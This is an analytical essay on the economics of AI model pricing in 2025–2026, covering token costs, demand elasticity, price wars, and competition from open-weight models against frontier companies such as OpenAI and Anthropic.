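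Extra usage brings in less revenue when customers pay a flat fee. Peterson cites a roughly fourfold rise in output tokens between June 2025 and March 2026 among firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise subscriptions.

### How customers cut their bills

Caching saves the most money on long, repetitive jobs. The company serving the model stores its processing of text the model has already read and charges much less to reuse it. If rereading costs a tenth of the normal price, the customer running the agent in the example above pays full price for 28,000 tokens and a tenth of that rate for the other 162,000. The reading bill falls from 76 cents to 18. The server skips most of the repeated computation, so caching reduces the seller's costs as well as its revenue.

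Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. In April 2026, Ramp customers paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 40 cents for its smaller Haiku 4.5. A firm that moved 70% of its tokens from Opus to Haiku would therefore have cut its bill by 42%. The largest teams on Vercel's gateway, those with more than 10 million requests a month, regularly use an average of 35 models.

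Only some teams are moving work to cheaper models. The median Vercel team's cost per token fell only 2.9% in July. A quarter of teams cut theirs by more than 30%, and most of these had been paying well above average. Another quarter paid at least 20% more per token, and most of these had been paying less than average.

Shorter answers help lower a customer's bill because output tokens typically cost three to five times as much as input tokens. A job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs $1.20 at Opus 5.5's prices. Halving the answer removes less than 5% of the tokens but saves 20 cents, a sixth of the bill. In October, *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) named models that use fewer tokens as a threat to OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth among businesses.

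### Switching supplier or buying more

Demirer and colleagues made the most careful estimate so far of how buyers respond to price. They combined price and usage data from OpenRouter's website with records of firms' model use on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Closed models seldom changed price after launch, so they estimated elasticity from open-weight models that several companies host at different prices. Each model is the same wherever it runs, so a difference in sales between hosts is more likely to reflect price than quality.

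The data contain 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one host on one day. A regression related the logarithm of tokens sold to the logarithm of price, holding constant the host's speed, its delay before answering and the length of text it accepts. Comparing all models on the same day gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models are both more expensive and more popular. Controlling for differences between models raised it to 1.08. Also controlling for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity gave 1.11. This last estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the data are consistent with an elasticity between about 0.7 and 1.5.

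This elasticity includes customers who switch hosts. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 tokens of the same model. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 111, while the other drops to 91. The first host's elasticity is about 1.1, but total sales have risen by only two tokens. If the second host matches the cut, customers have no reason to switch, and each host gains perhaps two tokens, which makes the elasticity of the whole market 0.2. In this invented example, the first host's revenue barely changes if it cuts its price alone, but falls by about 8% if its rival follows.

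Some of the measured response to price is automatic, because OpenRouter's software picks the host partly on price unless customers choose one themselves. Almost half of the usage is programming, much of it by start-ups and app developers, who may watch prices more closely than a bank or a hospital would.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that in the short run, lower prices are unlikely to produce a Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of a cheaper resource that their total spending on it rises. They don't rule one out in the long run, because firms take time to find uses for AI and build it into their work.

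New models provide some evidence that low prices can create demand. When Google released the fast, cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, total use on OpenRouter grew as people adopted it, and other popular models lost little use. Later that month Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost token for token. These are before-and-after comparisons, so something else could have raised demand in the weeks after Google's launch.

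### OpenAI's volume doubled in a month

OpenAI's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 10.3% in June 2026 to 12.8% in July, while the total number of tokens on the gateway grew by 59%. OpenAI's volume therefore rose to 1.98 times June's (1.59 × 12.8 ÷ 10.3). The average price of its tokens fell to 58% of the June level, so its volume had to reach 1.72 times June's (1 ÷ 0.58) for the total value of those tokens to break even. That value rose to 1.15 times June's (1.98 × 0.58).

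The average price fell because about 85% of the added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5 model, not because OpenAI cut its prices. OpenAI's other models also gained volume overall, so customers were adding cheap work rather than paying less for the work they already had. That is good for revenue, but we can't infer from the apparent elasticity, which is well above 1, what would happen if OpenAI halved the price of its best model.

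June was also unusual because customers sent OpenAI a smaller share of their token volume but more expensive work. From May to July, OpenAI's volume roughly doubled, and the value of those tokens rose by about three quarters. Vercel calculates that value from list prices, so OpenAI's actual income from this traffic may have grown more slowly if it gave discounts.

### Companies start watching the bill

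In the spring of 2026 some firms encouraged "tokenmaxxing", using as many tokens as possible. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year. But Amazon and Meta closed their internal leaderboards of token use in May, and Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Duolingo backed away from judging employees on their use of AI, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*.

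Bills had become hard to predict. Among the biggest spenders on Ramp, AI costs jump by 50% or more in about one month out of four. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, a consultant says a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

When prices fall, a firm with a fixed budget can buy more tokens and still spend the full amount, but when its agents start using more, it has to economise. Many firms now also make a mid-priced model the default for their staff, which directly reduces spending if employees don't use more of it.

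The top 1% of firms on Ramp cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, to about $7,200 a month. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* warned that many engineers take holidays in August. By October, spending had risen to $10,200, up 9% from September.

It is less clear whether customers recover what they spend on AI. Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Savings of that size may still be a good return. A firm with costs of $100 million that saves 5% gains $5 million, which would easily cover an AI bill of $1 million. The median firm on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI. If an hour of an employee's time costs $50, AI has to save only 20 minutes a month to pay for itself.

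The top firms spend $10,200 per employee on AI each month, or about $122,000 a year. That is as much as many salaries, so these firms need far more output or fewer staff to justify it. Ramp estimates that the top 1% of businesses bring in 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. Kharazian adds that these firms are much alike, mostly technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital, so many of them could cut their AI spending at the same time if venture funding dried up.

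SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, argued that the largest customers were very unlikely to cut their API spending in 2026. It estimated that even Meta, which used 70 trillion tokens in February, accounted for only 3% to 5% of Anthropic's business. October's recovery supports this view so far.

The number of people available to give agents work also limits demand. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use drops sharply at weekends, as their other card spending does. If agents were working around the clock without human direction, use would be steadier. Token use could still grow, however, because the tasks people start on weekdays can become longer.

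### Could cheaper tokens alone cause a collapse?

Total spending has kept growing, though much more slowly than before. Ramp's *Spring 2026 business spending report* (2026) found that average monthly token spending on Ramp had grown 13-fold since January 2025. AI spending reached a new peak in October, but was only 1.65% higher than in September. With prices down 21%, that implies volume rose about 29%, barely more than the 27% needed to keep spending level.

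Ramp may understate the growth because its data cover only its own customers' purchases. It recorded a 0.5% rise in token spending on Anthropic in October, while Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by about 14% in roughly the same month. Anthropic's sales to large companies and foreign customers could explain some of the difference.

Ramp's average price fell 41% in the six months from March to September. If that pace continued, prices would fall by about 65% a year. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no other change in demand, revenue would be down roughly 40% after one year and 65% after two, more than enough for a collapse.

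But demand also grows at any given price, as models improve and more firms adopt them. If that underlying demand grew by 20% a year, revenue would fall by only about half over the two years, and at 70% a year it would hold steady. Anthropic's recent growth has been far faster than either rate, even after its price cuts. The assumed price decline is also probably too steep, because it is measured from a peak and partly reflects customers adding simple work on cheap models.

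Cheaper tokens alone are therefore unlikely to make revenue collapse, because underlying demand would have to nearly stop growing while prices kept falling quickly. A stall in revenue is much more plausible. Spending by Ramp's customers nearly stalled in October, when they used over a quarter more tokens but paid less than 2% more.

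## Can open-weight models undercut the leading companies?

Open-weight models are a harder problem for frontier companies than cutting their own prices. A company that cuts its prices can hope that customers will stay and buy more, but open-weight models let customers leave and buy from sellers other than the frontier companies.

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) and charges $10 per million output tokens to run it. Another company downloads the weights and rents a server for $30 an hour. If the server generates 15 million tokens an hour, it costs $2 per million tokens, so the company can charge $4 and make a profit. A third host can then charge $3. The price falls towards $2, and the developer has to follow or lose its customers. The other hosts don't have to recover the cost of training, which the developer paid.

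A company selling a closed model can't charge much more than the hosts of an equally good open-weight model do. If the closed model is better, the company can charge extra, but only up to what the improvement is worth to the customer plus the cost and trouble of switching.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

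| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

A model's lag grows every day after its release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on November 4, was 93 days behind by December 3. It scored 337 on the index, compared with 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323.

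Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

Open-weight models' lag behind the top closed models doesn't seem to be shrinking steadily towards zero. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extended the narrowing gap on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, in a straight line and projected that it would close on December 3, 2026. Dborin doubted this projection because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top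 closed models on the index. It had trailed by three points in October, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Artificial Analysis revises the index from time to time, which may explain part of the change, but Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 between October and December.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that would produce this pattern. A frontier company takes the lead by finding a new way to improve models, such as training them to reason at length or to work as agents. Other developers then work out what it did and close the gap. With each new method, open-weight models have taken about half as long as the previous time to catch up with the first closed model to use it. But the leaders keep finding new methods, so the gap reopens.

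### The price of a token and the price of a job

Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, but Willison points out that OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The cost per task depends on how many tokens a model uses. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives an average of $2.11 per task on the Intelligence Index. Opus 5.5 costs 2.8 times as much, or about $5.90, according to 송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*. The saving is therefore larger per task than per token, even though K3.1 Pro wrote 150 million tokens to complete the index, against a median of 87 million. Opus 5.5 must have used more tokens in total, including those it read, or had fewer of them billed at the lower rate for cached tokens.

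Kimi K3, the previous version, had tokens 40% cheaper than those of Claude Opus 4.8, but it cost more than Opus to run on a test of long office tasks and took nearly an hour per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

Weaker models offer much bigger savings. V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, costs 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Prices double at busy times. Opus 5.5's tokens cost 13 to 33 times as much as V4.1-Flash's. An earlier version, V4-Flash, cost less than a hundredth as much to run on benchmark tests as Claude Fable 5, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026).

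Ferreira (2026) warns in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* that V4.1-Flash is more likely than its closed competitors to hallucinate, or state false things as fact. A false statement does more damage in agent work than in a short answer because the agent may base many later steps on it.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares investors' responses to two Chinese models released eighteen months apart. DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science but cost far less. Its price was $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while o1-preview cost about 27 times as much, at $15 and $60.

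DeepSeek also reported that the computing to train its underlying model cost only $5.6 million, not counting earlier research, and that the later stage that taught the model to reason cost about $294,000. Outside estimates of the cost of training earlier leading models range from $79 million for GPT-4 to $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Taboga notes that most of the figures about DeepSeek come from the company itself and that later analysts doubted them.

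Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, also performed close to the best closed models, but its price was close to theirs. The last column below shows the cost of running the whole Intelligence Index with each model.

| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Output tokens per second | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 33 | $2,437 |
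| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | 73 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | 69 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | 58 | $3,753 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | 52 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | 177 | $712 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the index with K3 cost only 29% less. K3 generated about 130 million tokens, roughly twice the median, and was the slowest model in the table. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored a little lower but cost less than a third as much to run.

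Broad share indices fell by almost the same amount after each release, but different companies suffered the largest losses.

| | R1: January 24–27, 2025 | K3: July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| **Chips** | | |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| **Large US technology companies** | | |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
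| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| **US AI companies (pre-listing futures)** | | |
| OpenAI | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic | no data | −1.8% |
| **Chinese AI companies** | | |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| **Chinese conglomerates** | | |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

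According to Taboga, R1 changed what investors believed about the cost of making AI. If a good model needed so little computing power, the world would need fewer chips. K3 gave investors no reason to expect lower demand for chips. It added one more supplier at existing prices, which hurt Zhipu and MiniMax most because they sold similar models and little else. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open-weight models, but they can earn money from AI through their cloud services, phones and hundreds of millions of customers.

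These are raw price changes, and other events also moved shares on the same days. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chipmakers, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. The futures for OpenAI and Anthropic trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges. Taboga doesn't try to separate the effect of the models from these other factors, so the table can illustrate his explanation but can't prove it.

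Investors appear to have overreacted to R1. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025. A year later its quarterly revenue had reached $82 billion, as cheaper tokens and longer tasks increased the demand for computing.

Taboga concludes that open-weight models don't eliminate profits but move them between layers of the industry, such as chips, cloud services, models and applications. He compares this to open-source software in the 1990s. Free web servers helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for paid databases and, later, cloud computing. Microsoft at first fought Linux, a free operating system, but later sold it on its own cloud.

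This is better news for the industry as a whole than for OpenAI and Anthropic. Profits can move to cloud and chip companies while the model companies' revenue falls. Taboga acknowledges that companies lost money when others began giving away what they sold. Metered access to models brings in about four fifths of Anthropic's revenue.

### Who cut prices in 2026, and who raised them

The 2026 price war started in China. In late May, DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). Xiaomi then cut some of its prices by up to 99%. Jiang reports in *AI for less* (2026) that by mid-June Tencent had cut the price of one model by nearly 70%, MiniMax had halved the price of its new M3, and Alibaba was offering half off its best model in a seasonal sale.

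Moonshot instead raised its prices in July, charging 100 yuan per million output tokens for K3, compared with 27 yuan for the previous version, K2.6.

American companies began cutting prices two weeks later. On July 30 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80%, from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. On August 13 Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash at half the price of the previous version. On August 21 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model at the time, from $30 to $20 for three months, according to Huxiu's *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026). Anthropic cancelled a 50% price increase for Claude Sonnet 5 that it had planned for September 1.

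Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices on August 16 to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level. Quadrupling a price reverses a 75% cut. But the launch price of V4.1-Flash in September was low again, and in October Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro a third below K3.

Those who expect open-weight models to win think competition forced American companies to cut their prices. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) makes this case, and the prices of OpenAI's Sol models give it some support. In July, output tokens from GPT-5.6 Sol cost twice as much as those from Moonshot's K3. By October, Moonshot's price had fallen by a third and the Sol price by two thirds, so output tokens from K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol both cost $10. However, OpenAI's best model by then was GPT-6 Astra, so customers who wanted the best may not have seen the same fall.

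The companies gave other reasons. OpenAI credited more efficient software, and Anthropic said it wanted customers to be able to plan their costs. Both explanations may be true, but a company without competitors would probably have kept more of the savings as profit. Prices alone can't show whether OpenAI was more worried about Moonshot or about Google and Anthropic.

Sceptics see Chinese developers' price increases as a sign that the lowest prices couldn't last. An industry insider told Global Times in June that DeepSeek's price was approaching the cost of the electricity alone. If so, the price didn't cover the cost of the chips and had to rise. Huxiu cites a more favourable estimate, in which Chinese developers earn gross margins of 20% to 40% on metered sales.

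Public weights limit such price increases. If DeepSeek charged far more than its costs, other hosts could offer the same model for less. A lasting increase is therefore more likely to come from high hardware costs than from market power.

### Who uses open-weight models?

Taboga estimates that the share of tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell sharply in six months.

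| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from the four companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 trillion tokens | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four companies' volume still almost tripled between January and July 2026, while everyone else's grew more than fifteenfold. Much of the work done with open-weight models may therefore be new work, or work that nobody would have paid frontier prices for.

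OpenRouter's users are unusually free to switch models, because they only have to change one line of code. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models processed only 29% of tokens in June. But Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

Open-weight models' share of tokens also overstates the revenue that leading companies lose to them, because open-weight tokens are so cheap. Liu reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese, but Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories.

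The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue used OpenRouter data from May to September 2025 to study why buyers pay more for closed models. According to Taboga's summary of their results, closed models handled about 80% of tokens, although they cost eight times as much as open models (an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against 23 cents) and open models reached about 90% of their performance. Moving work to open models where possible would have saved users worldwide about $25 billion a year.

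At those prices, closed models would have accounted for about 97% of spending in 2025. If their share of tokens fell to 23% and prices stayed the same, they would still account for about 70%.

Some buyers may be wasting money, but a model with 90% of the performance can be worth much less than 90% of the price if someone has to find and fix its extra mistakes. Taboga thinks customers are also paying for reliability, for links to their other software and to avoid the cost of switching. Some customers told the researchers they were worried about security and legal responsibility.

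Developers gave similar reasons in a Mozilla survey. More of them use open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), and half use both, but open models reach production 12 percentage points less often. When naming obstacles, 27% cited the cost of machines, 26% security or compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but these answers are not very favorable to open models.

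### The case that the leaders will lose

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that training large models never gave anyone a lasting advantage. Most of the training data comes from the public internet, and developers publish many of the methods. In April 2024, Dario Amodei expected the best models of 2025 and 2026 to cost $5 billion to $10 billion each to train. DeepSeek then reported training R1 for less than $6 million. Grogan points out that OpenAI used less computing for the first stage of GPT-5's training than for GPT-4.5's, because later training on a smaller model worked better. He expects companies that build applications to take over the profits.

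The comparison with R1 sets the reported cost of DeepSeek's final training runs against a forecast for later, more capable models, which makes it less convincing. Grogan also appears to have been wrong about timing. He declared the era over in March 2026, but Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times that of a year earlier. He may still be right about where profits will end up, but Anthropic and OpenAI also build applications, such as the programming agents Claude Code and Codex.

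The economist Dean Baker argues in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026) that almost nobody needs the best models, because cheap Chinese ones can do the vast majority of tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell cheap models, but Baker writes: "They won’t make trillions of dollars a year selling cheap AI." At 50 cents per million output tokens, they would have to sell 10¹⁸ tokens (a billion billion) to earn $500 billion, and he considers that much demand implausible.

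Baker took his prices from an answer by Google's Gemini, so individual figures may be wrong, but the gap is so large that moderate errors wouldn't change the argument. His estimate of demand is more doubtful. He assumes that people ask for twenty-page papers with short prompts, whereas agents read far more than they write. Fireworks' 40 trillion tokens a day are about 1.5% of the 10¹⁸ tokens a year in his estimate. The industry would reach his figure if it grew 70-fold from there, and OpenRouter's traffic grew more than 100-fold in eighteen months. But many of these tokens are input, which sells for less than 50 cents, so the growth needed is more than 70-fold.

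He is also answering a different question. If OpenAI and Anthropic never reach $500 billion, their investors may lose a great deal, but the companies could still keep their present revenue of about $131 billion. That revenue would fall if the customers who now pay for expensive models decided they didn't need them. Baker's earlier *Is CoreWeave's Very Bad Week the Beginning of the End* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Following Ed Zitron, he believes many of the biggest spenders are unprofitable start-ups, and a start-up running out of money has a strong reason to accept a slightly worse model for a tenth of the price.

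Some customers have already switched to open-weight models. Taboga cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. One entrepreneur told Liu that GLM-5.2, running on his own server, was as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work.

### What a free model does not include

A model's weights are only one part of what a company buys. Taboga lists five others that can come with them, which economists call complementary assets: software that runs the model and handles its errors, tools such as web browsers, search systems that supply current information, enough machines, and a supplier's promises about security and support. A hospital that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets no such promises, so it has no supplier to sue if the model leaks a patient's records.

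Running K3 would also take a lot of hardware. It has 2.78 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, the weights alone fill nearly three terabytes of memory. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top model on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below it.

Most customers can avoid these problems by paying a host. Hosts can also make up for a developer's lack of capacity. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of launching K3 because it had run out of machines. Nobody else could serve the model until Moonshot published the weights, about July 27. After that, any company with spare machines could sell access to K3, so the shortage held back Moonshot more than it did open-weight models.

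A company that hosts an open-weight model can also offer contracts, support and data protection, which don't come with the downloaded weights. This weakens the argument from complementary assets, since Amazon or Microsoft can provide these services for an open-weight model just as well as Anthropic can for Claude. Habits and software built around one supplier's product are harder to replace. A firm that has spent a year fitting Claude Code into its systems has to redo some of that work if it leaves.

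Security worries apply mainly to services run from China, where the law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech Republic adopted a similar restriction that July. When an American host runs a Chinese model on American machines, the prompts don't go to China. The buyer still has to check the model for hidden flaws or biases, which is difficult. A bill to keep Chinese models out of US federal agencies had not passed by August 2026, and it would not stop private companies from using them.

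Licences can restrict hosting too. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. A developer could go further and demand a share of every host's sales, which would limit how far prices could fall. But DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and sell the model freely, so a developer with stricter terms would have to offer something better.

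### Will developers keep publishing their best models?

Training a model is expensive, and a developer that publishes the weights gives its competitors a product to sell. Moonshot, whose annual recurring revenue was only about $300 million in June 2026, sold K3 and K3.1 Pro for eleven or twelve days before publishing the weights. It could earn more by waiting longer, but if it waited six months, the models would do much less to hold down the prices of the newest closed models.

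Governments might also restrict open releases. Caixin's *DeepSeek发布新模型 称成为新的最优性价比模型* (2026) reports that China restricted or banned exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power in October 2026. If China extended these rules to model weights, the strongest open releases would stop. American developers would still publish some models, including Amazon's Ergo, but Ergo is about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure.

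Some developers already hold back abilities they consider dangerous. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing it, which lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). Customers who need a model for cybersecurity work therefore have a reason to stay with closed models.

However, nobody can take back weights that are already public. If every developer stopped publishing weights, hosts could still sell access to K3.1 Pro, and that would limit the price of any closed model that was no better.

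Open-weight developers may also depend on the companies they undercut, because they can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3. If open-weight models are catching up largely through distillation, frontier companies could slow them by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding their own models' reasoning.

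Taboga gives a technical reason why copying may fail on long tasks. A copied model learns what the stronger one did, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a small chance *ε* of going wrong at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one error in *T* steps is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

If a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong in about 10% of 100-step tasks and 63% of 1,000-step tasks. The developer can fix this with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, so that it learns to recover from mistakes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* credits the model's gains to much more training after the initial stage, mainly reinforcement learning of this kind. Preventing distillation would probably slow open-weight developers down, but it wouldn't stop them.

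### Routine work and hard work

A closed model is worth its higher price if it prevents enough failures. Let *p* be the cost of an attempt, *s* the chance of success and *F* the cost to the customer of a failed attempt. The closed model is the better buy if

$$p_{\text{closed}} - p_{\text{open}} < (s_{\text{closed}} - s_{\text{open}})\,F$$

An average Intelligence Index task costs about $3.80 more with Opus 5.5 than with K3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on practical computer tasks, Moonshot reports success rates of 66.4% for Opus and 65.7% for K3.1 Pro. If the price difference per task were the same on Terminal-Bench, Opus would be worth the extra money only if a failure cost more than about $540, or nearly eleven hours of an employee's time at $50 an hour.

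K3.1 Pro does much worse at rebuilding whole programs, scoring 31.5% on ProgramBench compared with 65.0% for a closed rival. If the rival cost as much as Opus, it would be the better buy whenever a failure cost more than about $11, or 14 minutes of the employee's time. These figures are rough because costs per task vary a lot between tests, but the contrast is so large that even big errors wouldn't erase it.

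Open-weight models have already undercut the leading companies on routine work. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep some of this business with small models of their own, but at prices close to those of open-weight models. They already earn little from it. The larger danger is that customers who still send routine work to expensive models out of habit could switch to cheaper ones.

Suppose easy tasks make up 70% of the frontier companies' revenue, and all of that work moves to open-weight models within two years. To keep total revenue from falling below half its old level, the remaining 30% would have to grow by two thirds over those two years, or about 29% a year, which is modest for this industry. The 70% figure is one entrepreneur's estimate of his own workload, and the share of revenue is probably lower because easy tasks tend to use fewer tokens than hard ones. Open-weight models could well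 cause revenue to stall this way, but a collapse would also require demand for hard tasks to grow slowly.

Frontier companies are much safer on difficult tasks than on routine ones, as long as they keep releasing better models. Their lead lasts only three to six months, so they have to keep paying for research to keep the same customers. A better score also doesn't fully protect a model's price. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol's output tokens by a third in August, although the model had outscored K3 on the Intelligence Index, so the more likely loss on difficult tasks is profit margin. If closed models stopped improving, open-weight models would probably catch up within months, and customers with difficult tasks could then switch as easily as those with routine tasks can now.

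## Could rivalry among the leading companies remove their profits?

Better models protect the frontier companies from open-weight competitors, but not from each other. Suppose two companies sell equally good models. Each spends $4 billion a year on training and pays 40 cents for the computing each job uses. Customers buy 20 billion jobs a year at $1 each, half from each company. Each company earns a yearly profit of $2 billion ($10 billion of revenue, less $4 billion for serving and $4 billion for training).

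One company cuts its price to 90 cents and wins 15 billion of the jobs. Its profit rises to $3.5 billion, while its competitor loses $1 billion. The competitor then matches the cut, they split the market again, and each makes a profit of $1 billion. At 80 cents neither makes a profit, although their combined revenue has fallen only from $20 billion to $16 billion.

The price can fall further, because at 70 cents each job still brings in 30 cents more than it costs to serve. Both companies lose money, but they would lose more by turning customers away. Stopping training would save $4 billion, but the company that stopped would soon have the worse model. An industry can stay large and useful but unprofitable in this way for years. But undercutting helps a company only if it has enough spare machines to serve the customers it wins.

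Rivalry also affects who benefits when computing gets cheaper. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a single AI provider selling to two competing firms and finds that falling computing costs raise the provider's profit. A provider with close rivals may have to pass the saving on to its customers.

### Is AI like the airline business?

In *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2025) compares this outcome to the airline business, in which companies provide a valuable service but keep little of that value as profit. He describes two other ways the boom could end badly. AI could be like virtual reality, on which Meta spent $77 billion without finding many buyers outside gaming, or like the American railways, which were very useful but didn't earn enough to repay their debts before the crash of 1873.

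The virtual-reality comparison has already failed, because customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic about $131 billion a year. The railway comparison is about borrowing too much too early, which can ruin even a company with no competitors.

Between 1945 and 2000, the world's airlines earned a total of $36 billion, or 0.8% of their sales, according to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. In the following decade they lost more than they had earned in the previous fifty years. Even now they earn 6.8% on the capital invested in them, less than the 8.2% that capital costs.

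Airlines and AI companies both have high fixed costs and sell something they can't store. An empty seat is worthless after take-off, and so is an idle hour on a chip. Dubach thinks AI companies are more exposed, because a customer can switch models by changing two lines of code. But one airline's seats are much like another's year after year, while AI models keep improving. A company with a clearly better model can charge more until the others catch up.

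Smith later became less confident in the comparison. In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (2026), he called low margins "still possible" but noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled ahead of Meta and xAI. He also expected cybersecurity to protect their profits. If attackers use the best model, defenders need one at least as good, so neither side can settle for a cheaper one.

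He warned that Google and Chinese developers might catch up if progress slowed. Google caught up within months, even though progress had not slowed. It released several frontier models between October 13 and November 18.

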